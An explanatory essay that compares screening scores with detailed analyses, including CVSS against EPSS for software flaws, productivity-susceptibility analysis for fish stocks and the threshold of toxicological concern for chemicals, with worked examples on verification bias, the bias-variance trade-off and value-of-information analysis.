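Organisations have far more known flaws in their software than they can fix at once. Many prioritise them using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. CVSS applies fixed rules to facts such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much damage an attack could do. A newer alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), uses a statistical model trained on past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains both systems.

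FIRST published a comparison of the two covering 139,473 flaws as they stood on 1 October 2023. Its data showed attacks on 3,852 of them over the next 30 days.

| Rule | Flaws flagged | Flagged flaws that were attacked | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 (4%) | 82% | 43% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 (65%) | 63% | 99% |

The CVSS rule caught most of the attacked flaws, largely because it flagged more than half of all flaws. Picking the same number at random would have caught 57% of the attacked ones. EPSS produced a list about one-twentieth as long, and nearly two-thirds of the flaws on it were attacked. FIRST released a fourth version of EPSS in March 2025, so the EPSS figures here are for an older version.

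The basic CVSS score is meant to measure how bad an attack would be, and FIRST warns users not to treat it as a measure of risk. A flaw that could shut down a hospital may deserve a repair even if an attack is unlikely, and EPSS does not account for the damage. But an organisation that fixes every flaw scoring above 7 and leaves the rest is using a severity score to predict attacks, and the score predicts them poorly. EPSS's developers can learn from thousands of attacked flaws and correct the model when it is wrong, but PSA's developers had no comparable record of stocks that collapsed after a low score.

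At these cut-offs, EPSS missed 1,417 attacked flaws, compared with 686 for CVSS. Although EPSS is the better predictor, a security team that switched to it from CVSS and used the 10% cut-off would leave more attacked flaws unfixed than before. The team could lower the EPSS cut-off to catch more of them and still have a much shorter list than with CVSS.

### Mistakes that nobody looks for

Even the software data miss some attacks. FIRST learns about attacks mainly from sensors that detect known patterns. If the sensors have no pattern for attacks on a particular flaw, the flaw counts as unattacked, and a low score for it looks correct.

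Tiered assessment has a much larger blind spot built into it. If a fisheries agency carries out stock assessments only on species that PSA has flagged, it doesn't find out whether PSA missed any species at risk. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It occurs in medicine when only people who test positive are sent for the definitive examination, so nobody discovers the illness in those who tested negative.

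The invented screen from the first section flagged 360 of 1,000 stocks, 90 of them in danger, and missed ten others in danger among the 640 it cleared. Its sensitivity is therefore 90%. If the agency assesses only the flagged stocks, it won't find the ten that the screen missed, and could conclude that the sensitivity is 100%. It will find the 270 false alarms, because it paid for an assessment of each one. It could easily decide that the screen is too cautious and raise the cut-off, with no way of noticing the extra stocks it would then miss.

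To find stocks that screening wrongly cleared, an agency can assess a random sample of the cleared stocks. The sample must be large because these errors are rare. If ten of 640 cleared stocks had been wrongly cleared, checking 32 would give the agency only about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. It would have to check about 165 for a 95% chance.

Counts of how far a screen narrows a list have the same problem. Fulton and colleagues describe a 2019 assessment of the Australian trawl fishery that began with 524 species and, after several rounds, ended with 12 at high or extreme risk. Narrowing the list saved a lot of work, but it does not show that the species dropped along the way were safe.

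Zhou and colleagues avoided the usual form of this bias because their stocks had been assessed for reasons other than a high PSA score. But their sample still included only stocks that people had thought worth assessing. Comparing PSA scores with stock assessments may also become harder in Australia, where species with regular assessments now skip PSA. Fulton and colleagues recommended that change to save effort, but advised keeping the target stocks in if many other species still went through PSA, because they help people interpret the other scores. They also noted that the main Australian reports did not regularly compare PSA results with fuller assessments.

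### A good ranking and a safe pass mark

A screening score can rank cases well and still have a dangerous pass mark. For example, subtracting half a point from every PSA score would keep the species in the same order but let many more of them pass.

*Validation of Productivity Analysis for Data Limited Stocks* (Kell, Taylor and Palma, 2020) provides some of the better evidence for ranking. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna lists over a hundred species but had formally assessed only 15 stocks. Kell and colleagues therefore used a worldwide database of stock assessments to test whether simple measures of growth and maturity could identify the least productive tenth of well-studied stocks. For each measure, they tried every possible cut-off and plotted the share of unproductive stocks it correctly flagged against the share of other stocks it wrongly flagged.

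The measures did well, even though some had only a weak relationship with productivity overall. Growth rate, for example, had a correlation of just 0.35 with the share of the stock that boats could sustainably take. Kell and colleagues explain that picking out the least productive stocks depends only on the ends of the range, so ranking errors in the middle matter little. This agrees with the simulations, where very low and very high scores were informative. However, the evidence is thin. Kell and colleagues modelled 29 stocks, so the least productive tenth contained only about three. They also tested only productivity, which was the less important half of PSA in the simulations.

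That may be enough for an agency deciding what to study first. But MSC's pass marks correspond to V scores of 2.64 and 3.18, and Hordyk and Carruthers found that the simulated risk could be anything from 0 to 1 when V was between 2.5 and 3.5. Hordyk and Carruthers also calculated susceptibility with a geometric or ordinary mean, whereas MSC's guidance rescales the product of the marks, which usually gives a lower V. The accuracy figures from the simulations therefore don't directly apply to MSC's version, and its usually lower scores are no reason to expect it to miss fewer dangers.

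To test the pass mark directly, researchers would fully assess stocks that had only just passed and count how many were in danger. The sample would have to come from the kind of fisheries that MSC certifies on limited data, because the same cut-off passes more stocks in danger where overfishing is common. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how many such stocks would be too many, since any cut-off that passes some fisheries will pass some stocks in danger.

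## Does a detailed analysis predict better when data are scarce?

Checking a score against a full assessment makes sense only if the assessment predicts better. A detailed analysis takes more into account, but it also has more quantities to estimate, and with few data the estimates can be so poor that a crude rule predicts better.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide a method's average squared error into three parts:

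average squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the facts in use. Bias is the error a method makes consistently, whatever sample the analyst has. Variance comes from estimation, because a different sample would give different estimates and so different predictions.

A fixed rule such as PSA has bias but no estimation variance, because its weights aren't fitted to data. A fitted model can have much less bias if its form is roughly right, but each estimated parameter adds variance. In ordinary regression, the added error is about the noise variance times the number of parameters, divided by the number of observations.

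Suppose a fixed rule has a squared bias of 0.25 in those units, and a model with 10 fitted parameters has no bias.

| Observations | Error of the fixed rule, beyond noise | Error of the fitted model, beyond noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The two methods have equal error at 40 observations, which is the number of parameters divided by the rule's squared bias (10 ÷ 0.25). The model would need more data to match a less biased rule. If the squared bias were 0.05, it would need 200 observations. Noise adds 1 to every figure in the table, so with 20 observations the total error is 1.25 for the rule and 1.50 for the model.

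The table overstates how well the model performs when data are scarce. A more exact formula for normally distributed data puts the break-even point at about 51 observations. For a fish stock surveyed once a year, collecting that many could take half a century or longer, because each year's figures usually resemble the previous year's and so add less information than an independent observation would.

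An analyst cannot detect the problem by checking how well the model fits the data used to build it. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes an experiment in which two researchers built 150 economic models from randomly chosen variables. By the usual statistics, the models fitted past data about as well as established models in economics journals.

### Equal weights and fitted weights

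Psychologists faced this trade-off when predicting how people would turn out. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared regression, which estimates the best weight for each fact, with a rule that weights every fact equally. For the equal-weight rule, he put the facts on a common scale, set each one so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome, and added them up.

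One of his examples, retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), used just two facts to predict whether couples were happy. It subtracted how often they argued from how often they had sex, and the sign of the result was right for 40 of 42 couples.

The table gives the correlations between prediction and outcome for three of the groups Dawes discusses. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

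| Outcome | Cases | Facts | Equal weights | Fitted weights, same cases | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students | 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 111 students | 3 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The weights fitted by regression always did best on the cases used to fit them. In the two small groups, they lost much of that accuracy on new cases and did worse than equal weights. In the group of 861 patients, they lost none and clearly did better than equal weights. Human experts had the same facts but did worse than equal weights in all three groups.

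Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 observations per fact before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. With 10 facts, that is 150 to 200 observations, far more than the 40 in the first example. Fitted weights need this many observations to do better because equal weights often have little bias. Quite different weights can still produce similar rankings. For example, if two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second double.

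This is some defence of PSA's equal weights, which look arbitrary. But equal weights work well only if experts have picked facts that matter and know whether each one raises or lowers risk. In the simulations by Hordyk and Carruthers, some of the PSA attributes did not meet these conditions. Among stocks with the worst score for how fast the population can grow, risk fell as age at maturity rose, the opposite of what PSA assumes. The three attributes that together beat the full set of twelve were the population's growth rate, the size at which boats catch the fish, and whether discarded fish survive.

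Dawes also defends equal weights mainly for choosing the best candidates from a group. He uses correlation as his measure because it reflects how well a method ranks people. A ranking suits a university with 20 places to fill, but not a certifier applying a pass mark.

His regressions were also not detailed analyses in the sense used here, because they used the same facts as the equal-weight rule. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of estimating weights. A stock assessment also adds both new information, such as a series of surveys, and a model of how fish grow and die. Either could make it more accurate than a score, even when some of its parameters are uncertain.

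### What forecasters have found

Green and Armstrong reviewed a much wider range of methods, in areas including sales, elections, air travel and economic indicators. They found 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasts in 32 papers, and the simple method was about as accurate or more accurate in 81 of the comparisons (84%). In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

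They define a simple method as one that its users can understand, however many variables it has. One of their best examples is a model of US presidential elections that gave equal weight to all 27 variables from nine published models. Its errors were 29% smaller than those of the most accurate of the nine. The model counts as simple by their definition, despite its size. It uses more information than any of the nine models without estimating any weights, which keeps down both bias and variance.

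The 27% figure is a rough estimate. Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude, don't claim to have found every study, and decided for themselves which methods were complex. Of the 97 comparisons, 62 involved extending a past trend. Only 23 involved models of what causes the outcome, the kind most like a stock assessment, though the simple method did about as well or better in 19 of those. The review is good evidence that complexity often doesn't improve accuracy, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much accuracy a particular complex model would lose.

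Complex methods did better in later forecasting competitions. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run a series of these, the M competitions, in which entrants forecast data that the organisers hold back. In *The M4 competition*, Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) recall that simple methods did as well as sophisticated ones in the early contests. In M4, which used 100,000 series, sixteen methods beat a simple combination of standard forecasts. The winner, a hybrid of a traditional statistical method and a neural network, beat that combination by 9.4%.

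Greater complexity did not guarantee more accurate forecasts. According to the first account of the results, *The M4 Competition* (2018), all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the simple combination. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods combined mostly statistical forecasts.

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports larger gains. The organisers gave entrants more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, along with prices and holidays, and asked them to forecast the next 28 days. The best simple benchmark used each product's past sales in each store to forecast its future sales there, giving more weight to recent days, and then added up the results. The winning entry beat this benchmark by 22.4%.

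His method used 220 machine-learning models, each trained on all the products in a store or in one section of a store. A model could learn from thousands of products how sales respond to a holiday and apply this to a product with a short or erratic record. The full data set contained up to about 59 million daily sales figures, so even a model with many parameters had plenty of observations per parameter. He combined the models' forecasts using equal weights.

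Even with all these data, only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the simple benchmark. Another 257 had submitted a forecast that would have beaten it but chose a different one as their final entry. An organisation that builds one elaborate model is in the position of a typical team, since it can't know beforehand whether its model will be among the best.

The gains also depended on what the teams were forecasting. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% on Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% on sales of individual products, where a few random purchases can dominate the figures.

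M5 supports using an elaborate model when it can learn from many similar cases with known outcomes. EPSS, which predicts attacks on software flaws, has many such cases, but an assessor with one little-studied fish stock does not. Pooling data from other stocks might help, but the well-studied stocks are not typical of the rest.

### Models that return their own assumptions

A stock assessment needs many inputs that nobody has measured for a little-studied stock. The analyst has to fill the gaps with default values, often borrowed from similar species. The result is in tonnes and percentages, like that of any other assessment, but it may depend almost entirely on those defaults.

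Suppose that the only record for an invented stock is its catch, which has settled at 1,000 tonnes a year under steady fishing. The analyst uses a standard model in which the population grows by 20% a year when it is small, and more slowly as it approaches its original, unfished size:

yearly growth = 0.2 × current stock × (1 − share of the original stock left)

In a steady stock, this growth equals the catch. But the analyst also needs to know how much of the original stock is left. With no data on this, the analyst enters a default of 60%. A more pessimistic colleague enters 30%.

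| | Default of 60% left | Default of 30% left |
|---|---|---|
| Catch according to the model | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Current stock | 12,500 tonnes | 7,100 tonnes |
| Share caught each year | 8% | 14% |
| Share that gives the largest lasting catch | 10% | 10% |
| Verdict | No overfishing | Overfishing |

Both versions match the catch record exactly, so a good fit cannot show which is right. If the analyst allows only for a 2% error in the catch records, the first version puts the stock at 12,500 tonnes, give or take 250, which looks very precise even though 7,100 tonnes fits the records equally well.

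An analyst can detect this with a sensitivity analysis, which involves changing each assumption in turn and rerunning the model to see how much the answer changes. Doubling the growth rate to 40% halves the estimated stock to 6,250 tonnes but doesn't change the first verdict, because the boats now take 16% of the stock and the limit rises to 20%. Changing the share left from 60% to 30% reverses the verdict. In this model, the verdict is overfishing whenever the assumed share is below 50%, whatever the growth rate, so the analyst's choice of share decides the verdict.

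This means the fishery should spend its research money on finding out how much of the stock is left, and managers should ignore the result of the analysis until that is known.

The same check can also help the simpler SAFE method. The invented fish from the earlier sections was only just within its SAFE limit, and that result assumed the standard 0.67 chance that the net holds a fish it meets. If the true chance were above 0.70, the fish would be over the limit, so nobody should rely on the result without checking the net.

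How much a sensitivity analysis reveals depends on the range of values the analyst tries. Varying the share left only between 55% and 65% would have made the first verdict look solid. Changing one assumption at a time can also miss two small errors that matter only in combination. If the model leaves something out, such as dead fish that the crew throws back without recording, changing the other settings may not reveal it.

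### Simulating a range of plausible cases

Hordyk and Carruthers recommend a third option, which is to assess the stock with the kind of simulation they used to test PSA. The analyst starts from roughly the facts that PSA uses and runs the model, which fisheries scientists call an operating model, for many plausible versions of the stock, drawing uncertain values at random from a range. Each run also includes random good and bad years for breeding.

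The analyst also throws out combinations of facts that are impossible or very unusual. For example, Hordyk and Carruthers note that fish usually mature before 60% of their maximum age and at 30% to 90% of their maximum length.

These checks show a flaw in how the precautionary default scored the invented fish. When its age and size at maturity were unknown, it got a 3 for both, the mark for a fish that matures after 15 years and at more than 200 cm. But its maximum age was 14 years and its maximum size was 70 cm. By the usual proportions, it would mature before it was about eight and a half and at no more than 63 cm, so neither mark could be higher than 2. Its V would then be at most 3.21, not 3.37. That is still just inside the high-risk category, but an assessor could rule out the impossible marks without running a simulation.

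An operating model can show which unknown matters most. It also lets managers compare the likely effects of different measures, such as a smaller catch and a larger mesh, which a PSA score can't do directly. In Hordyk and Carruthers's simulations of the standard PSA, the most useful fact depended on the state of the stock. It was the size at which boats caught the fish if the stock was badly depleted, and how well the population replenished itself at low numbers if the stock was in good condition and lightly fished. An assessor who doesn't know the state of the stock therefore can't be sure which fact is most worth measuring.

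Hordyk and Carruthers argue that an operating model needs about as much information as PSA. That seems a little optimistic, because their own model also needed the current state of the stock, the future fishing rate and the variation in breeding from year to year, none of which the standard PSA requires. They handled the first two by running a separate set of simulations for each value they tried.

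Keeping such results separate is better than blending them into one probability. In the example of the 1,000-tonne catch, suppose the analyst samples the remaining share of the stock uniformly between 20% and 80%. Half of the runs will show overfishing. If the range is 40% to 80%, only a quarter will. The difference comes from the analyst's choice of range and reflects no new information about the fish. A report that gives the result for each level of depletion makes it clear that the actual level is unknown.

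This study also has not shown that operating models predict real stocks better than PSA does. It used an operating model to define the true risk, so any difference between PSA and that model counted as a PSA error. Running many cases avoids the variance that comes from fitting parameters to a few observations, but if the model's basic form is wrong, every run has the same bias. A stronger argument for simulation is that its assumptions are easier to test than those behind a PSA score, because anyone can see the assumed ranges, change them and run the model again.

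Simulated outcomes may also be easier to understand than ordinary statistics. Green and Armstrong cite a study in which people used information about uncertainty better when they could watch simulated outcomes. In another study they cite, 90 economists from leading universities got about two-thirds of their answers wrong when asked to interpret standard regression results.

A model can be open to inspection and still be too difficult for most of the people it affects to check. A fisher can check a PSA score with a calculator. To check an operating model, the fisher would need to know how the software represents breeding, growth and fishing, or trust someone who does. Free software and online databases have made the models much easier to run, as Hordyk and Carruthers point out, and adding a species takes little extra computing. Most of the work is in choosing ranges that specialists will accept,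 and for a fishery with 600 species that could take far longer than filling in the PSA marks.

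## When may a screening score replace the detailed analysis?

Choosing defensible ranges for 600 species is worth the effort only if the results would change what managers do. An assessor can use the screening score alone when the detailed analysis would cost more than the loss it is likely to prevent.

### Working out when to stop

Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are dangerous, and a screen has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity. It clears five of the dangerous cases and 540 of the safe ones, so the chance that a cleared case is dangerous is 5 in 545, or about 0.9%.

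The assessor could send a cleared case to a detailed analysis with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The analysis costs 10 (in thousands of dollars, say), a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 50. The expected costs are:

Stopping at the score: 0.0092 × 1,000 = 9.2

Analysing: 10 + (0.0092 × 0.2 × 1,000) + (0.9908 × 0.1 × 50) = 10 + 1.8 + 5.0 = 16.8

The analysis would catch most of the remaining dangerous cases, but it costs more than it saves, partly because it raises false alarms of its own. Even a perfect analysis could save only 9.2, which is less than the analysis costs. An assessor can compare this maximum saving with the cost without knowing how accurate the analysis is.

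If a miss costs 10,000, stopping costs about 92 and analysing costs about 33, so the analysis is worth doing. The two options cost the same when a miss costs about 2,040.

The answer also depends on the screen's accuracy and the base rate, which assessors often don't know.

| Assumptions | Chance that a cleared case is dangerous | Cost of stopping | Cost of analysing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.9% | 9 | 17 |
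| A miss costs 10,000 | 0.9% | 92 | 33 |
| Screen's sensitivity is 75% | 4.4% | 44 | 24 |
| 30% of cases are dangerous | 3.4% | 34 | 22 |

Each of the last three rows changes one assumption in the first example, and each change makes the detailed analysis worthwhile. An assessor who believes that a screen catches 95% of dangerous cases, when it catches 75%, will wrongly skip that analysis.

The calculation assumes that the analysis works as well on cases the screen missed as on others. It may do worse on the missed cases, because both methods could rely on the same faulty map of where a fish lives. If the analysis caught only half of the missed cases, its cost in the second row would rise from 33 to 61, which is still less than 92, but by a much smaller margin.

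Another option is to take precautions without further analysis. This costs about 50 per cleared case, because nearly all cleared cases are safe and the precautions would be wasted. The analysis overlooks one dangerous case in five, so precautions are cheaper than relying on it once a miss costs more than about 19,000. In this example, the analysis is worth buying only when a miss costs between roughly 2,000 and 19,000.

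Economists call this calculation value-of-information analysis. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) describes it as a way to estimate the economic gain from reducing uncertainty with more data, and notes that earlier applications to chemicals did not explicitly account for the time needed to get the data. A companion presentation (EPA, 2023) subtracts the costs of delay and testing from the value the results would have if they were available immediately. In the example, the analysis saves about 58 when a miss costs 10,000, so stopping is better if the delay costs more than that.

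*A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) reports that a full set of toxicity tests for a pesticide can cost $8 million to $16 million, and that testing and assessment can take eight years or more. It compares tests by their cost per year of correct regulatory decisions, giving later years less weight. In one example, a test costs $5 million, takes ten years and leads to the correct decision 90% of the time. Over 20 years, with a discount of 3% a year, that test costs about $850,000 per year of correct decisions. By the same formula, a $5 million test that took one year and was right only 75% of the time would cost about $465,000 per year of correct decisions.

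In a comparison of five hypothetical tests, a fivefold cut in cost or time could matter more than a fivefold cut in uncertainty. Uncertainty mattered about as much as cost and time when regulators had to distinguish between small differences in risk. But the comparison treats all wrong decisions alike. A quick test that is right 75% of the time might be wrong mainly about dangerous chemicals, so regulators also need to know the consequences of its errors before they let it replace a slower test.

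Past analyses can show how often a detailed test changes the decision. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has been checking this for food enzymes, and its *Retrospective review of 90-day toxicity studies for regulatory assessment of food enzymes* (2026) gives preliminary results for 258 rodent studies, most of which raised no safety concern. A test that nearly always gives the same result prevents few losses, though one serious finding could still justify many studies that raise no concern.

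### Chemicals that need no tests of their own

Food contains traces of many substances that nobody has tested, such as the breakdown products of pesticides. For some of these, regulators use a screening threshold called the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC). The TTC is a daily intake so low that a substance is unlikely to cause harm, even if assessors know only its chemical structure. If people take in less than this, the assessment can end there.

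In *Correlation of Structural Class with No-Observed-Effect Levels*, Munro, Ford and colleagues (1996) derived the main thresholds from animal studies of 613 chemicals. They collected 2,941 no-effect levels (doses at which a study found no effect) and kept the most cautious one for each chemical, from the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. When that level came from a shorter study, they divided it by three to approximate the result of a long one.

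They then sorted the chemicals into three classes using an existing set of 33 questions, mostly about chemical structure. In each class they found the fifth percentile, the dose that 95% of the no-effect levels exceed. They divided that dose by 100, the usual safety factor for setting human limits from animal studies.

| Structural class | Chemicals | Fifth percentile (milligrams per kg of body weight a day) | Threshold (micrograms per kg of body weight a day) |
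|---|---|---|---|
| I: simple structure, which the body processes easily | 137 | 3.0 | 30 |
| II: between the other two | 28 | 0.91 | 9 |
| III: structure gives no strong reason to presume safety | 448 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

For Class III, a hundredth of 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day is 1.5 micrograms per kilogram per day, so a person who weighs 60 kg could take in 90 micrograms a day.

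In Class III, 24 of the 448 chemicals had no-effect levels below the fifth percentile, but these levels were still about 3 to 90 times the threshold. Using the fifth percentile therefore does not mean that one chemical in 20 is harmful at the threshold. A factor of three is a small margin, though, since people may be more sensitive than rats. Munro and colleagues considered using the first percentile, which would cut the Class III threshold from 90 micrograms a day to 20 and raise the smallest factor to 15. They kept the fifth partly because the no-effect levels they used were already cautious, and partly because none of the 24 chemicals was a food additive or a common food ingredient. They say the first percentile would not substantially change the margin of safety, which seems to understate a fivefold improvement for the chemical with the smallest margin.

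*Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out EFSA's current rules for using the TTC, which its own scientists must follow. EFSA's web page on the method, *Threshold of toxicological concern*, still lists it as the latest guidance. Assessors must first search for toxicity data. They may not use the TTC if they find enough data for an ordinary assessment, or if EU food law requires the manufacturer to supply such data.

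They must also check a list of excluded substances. The list includes metals, proteins, nanomaterials and radioactive substances because the database does not represent them. It also includes substances whose properties make a general threshold unsafe, such as steroids, substances that build up in the body, and very potent carcinogens like the aflatoxins, which some moulds produce. EFSA revises the list as evidence changes. It removed a group called hydrazines after finding that only two of 57 would exceed a cancer risk of one in a million at the strictest threshold.

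The threshold of 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram a day applies to substances that may damage DNA or cause cancer. Organophosphates and carbamates, two chemical families that include many insecticides, have a threshold of 0.3. Everything else goes into one of the three structural classes. Assessors compare the threshold with the intake of people who eat a lot of the food in question, rather than with average intake.

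Suppose an untested substance belongs to Class III and heavy consumers take in 1 microgram per kilogram a day. If nothing suggests that the substance damages DNA, this intake is below the threshold of 1.5 and the risk is probably low. If there is such evidence, the intake is 400 times the limit for such substances, and EFSA must use another method to reach a conclusion. The judgement about DNA damage therefore matters far more than the exact structural class. When assessors base that judgement on computer predictions, More and colleagues recommend using at least two independent models.

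The rules for impurities in medicines show how much a threshold can depend on the base rate. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* gives a limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for impurities that can cause mutations. The original analysis assumed that about 10% of chemicals cause cancer, and estimated that this dose would keep the lifetime cancer risk below one in 100,000 for 99% of chemicals. The remaining 1% must all be carcinogens, so if 10% of chemicals are carcinogens, the dose could be too high for up to one in ten of them. The most potent groups have separate limits for this reason. Even so, the 99% figure overstates the protection for a substance that assessors already suspect of causing cancer.

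Later evidence mostly supports the TTC. More and colleagues cite several studies that reached similar thresholds from other data. *In Silico Prediction of Chronic Oral Reference Doses for PIANO Target Analytes* describes a comparison with official safe doses for individual chemicals, which were on average about six times higher than the TTC values. This suggests that the method usually errs on the side of caution, although some chemicals could still have a safe dose below the TTC. According to *AI redefine untargeted metabolomics*, participants at a 2025 international workshop reaffirmed the values and discussed replacing fixed cut-offs with ranges that show the uncertainty. Simon, Ryman and Becker, in *Value of information case study*, argue that a value-of-information analysis strongly supports the method. They worked with the American Chemistry Council, whose members would save money on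 tests, so their endorsement is not independent.

### Does PSA meet the same conditions?

A score can reasonably replace a detailed analysis when researchers have validated it on similar cases, it overstates risk more often than it understates it, and assessors know which cases it covers. The harm from missing a real risk should also be tolerable and reversible, and assessors should be able to move doubtful cases to a fuller analysis. The TTC meets most of these conditions. PSA meets fewer, and how many depends on who uses it.

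The threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) comes directly from measurements of harm, whereas the cut-offs in productivity-susceptibility analysis (PSA) come from dividing up a graph. Researchers have checked PSA against assessments of only a few dozen stocks, which were probably in better condition than neglected ones. The TTC database, by contrast, may well contain more toxic substances than a random sample would, because toxicologists had often chosen to test chemicals whose structures looked suspicious, as Munro and colleagues note.

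PSA also errs in both directions. It looked too strict when compared with stock assessments and too lenient in simulations. It may differ from the TTC partly because the TTC applies a hundredfold safety factor to every chemical, while PSA gets much of its caution from the precautionary default, which adds little for a species with complete data. Adding a safety factor to PSA would be difficult because the score does not estimate a quantity, such as a dose or death rate, that an assessor could sensibly divide by 100.

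Developers of the TTC have been fairly strict about which cases it covers. *Characterization of medical device constituents* argues that no existing threshold was suitable for non-cancer effects of untested chemicals in medical devices, and derives new ones from a database of medical device chemicals. An EFSA assessor has to show both that data are lacking and that the substance is of a kind the TTC covers. PSA users have also adapted their method to particular animals and regions, but MSC's only condition for using the RBF on a target stock is that reference points are missing. Missing reference points show that the certifier lacks data, but not that PSA works for that kind of stock.

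Whether a fishing mistake is reversible depends on the species. A fish that breeds at two years old may recover soon after managers cut the catch, but a shark that breeds at 20 could take decades. PSA's productivity marks are a rough guide to this, but the standard formula lets low susceptibility offset slow recovery. A species that scores 3 on three productivity attributes, 2 on the other four, and 1 on every susceptibility attribute has a V of 2.63 and just qualifies as low risk. If the map of its range is wrong, the error could do lasting damage. It would be sensible to require a second look at any slow-breeding species that PSA clears.

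Early warning can also limit the damage from a miss. When a certifier uses the RBF for a target stock, MSC requires monitoring of the stock's abundance and the fishery's catch, with at least one indicator the fishery tracks often enough to support its harvest strategy. The minimum is lower for non-target species. Qualitative information can be enough to estimate the PSA attributes, provided there is also enough information to support measures for managing the species. A decline in a non-target species could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

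*Alternaria* moulds, which grow on tomatoes and other crops, show how a screen can lead to a fuller analysis that still leaves some questions open. Tomato News' *EU the Commission investigates Alternaria toxins* reports that EFSA had estimated people's long-term intake of three of the toxins and found it above the relevant TTC, which indicated a need for toxicity data on the individual compounds. EFSA's updated assessment, *Alternaria toxins in food and feed* (2026), concludes that five of eight toxins can damage DNA, including two of the original three. The data on the third, tenuazonic acid, were still insufficient to decide. EFSA also continued to use the threshold alongside the new data. According to Food Safety Magazine, the general population's intake of some of the DNA-damaging toxins was above the strictest TTC.

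In Australia, a species that PSA flags can go on to a fuller analysis, but one that it clears has to wait for the next review. Relying on the score to clear a species may be acceptable if the species is productive and well monitored, and if missing a risk would do little harm relative to the expense of the analysis. Under MSC's rules, the score counts towards the verdict, so a fishery that fails must pay for better data if it wants a different result. That use is hard to justify, because the score has had little validation and errs in both directions.

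### The cost of too much precaution

Making an unreliable screen more cautious produces more false alarms, and the screen in the example already flags 455 of 1,000 cases, of which 360 (79%) are safe. How to handle a flagged case depends on the cost of a false alarm. In the table, a miss costs 1,000 and the analysis costs 10, as before.

| What happens to a flagged case | Cost if a false alarm costs 50 | Cost if a false alarm costs 500 |
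|---|---|---|
| Treat it as dangerous | 40 | 396 |
| Analyse it | 56 | 91 |
| Ignore the flag | 209 | 209 |

When a false alarm does little harm, as might be the case with a temporary catch limit on a species that few boats want, acting on the score is the best choice and the analysis is unnecessary. When the harm from a false alarm is 500, perhaps because the fishery loses its main buyer, acting on the score alone is worse than either doing the analysis or ignoring the flag. An assessor who counts only the harm from misses would treat the two cases alike.

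Without a further analysis, precautions make sense only if the chance of danger is above a certain level:

false alarm cost ÷ (false alarm cost + miss cost)

If a miss counts as a loss of 1,000, precaution is justified when the chance of danger is above about 5% for a false-alarm loss of 50, or above 33% for a false-alarm loss of 500. A flagged case has a 21% chance of being dangerous, so it justifies precaution in the first case but not the second. If a miss means extinction, the threshold may be close to zero, and heavy precaution is reasonable even if nearly every alarm is false.

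False alarms often harm the people with the least money. MSC acknowledges that its emphasis on quantitative data can exclude traditional small-scale fisheries and those in developing countries, and it offers the RBF partly to keep certification open to them. It also says that many fisheries with limited data may be very well managed, and that fisheries with good data would probably score lower under the RBF because the method is cautious. A small fishery may therefore enter the programme through the RBF but get a worse score than it would from a full assessment, which it can't afford.

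Research costs do not fall in proportion to a fishery's income. Suppose that filling the data gaps in a PSA costs $50,000. That is 0.5% of annual revenue for a fishery that earns $10 million a year, but half for one that earns $100,000. If both start with the same gaps and equally healthy stocks, the large fishery can afford the research to replace the high-risk scores that the precautionary default assigns to missing data, while the small one has to keep them. A fishery's PSA result then depends on its budget as well as the risk to its fish.

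Precaution can also increase risk elsewhere. A regulator who holds back a safe new chemical for eight years may leave a more harmful one in use. A buyer who drops a small fishery because of its score may switch to another that is no better for the sea. Assessments of the original case rarely include the effects of such substitutions, so they make extra caution look less harmful than it is.

This is not a reason to give small fisheries an easier pass mark, because a miss can be just as serious for them. A village that depends on one stock may suffer more from its collapse than a company with a large fleet that can fish elsewhere. It would be better to make false alarms less expensive for small fisheries to correct. Governments or certification bodies could pay for the missing measurements, or fisheries that catch the same species could share them, starting with the facts most likely to change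 the result. The invented fish in the earlier sections went from a conditional pass to a fail under the standard formula because nobody had recorded when it matured, and examining a sample of the catch might be enough to find out.

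## What should be done when the two methods disagree?

If a fishery pays for the missing data, a detailed analysis may then clear a fish that the score had rated as high risk. Both methods can still be working properly, because a cautious screen is supposed to raise false alarms. Every disagreement that Zhou and colleagues found between PSA and the stock assessments was of this type.

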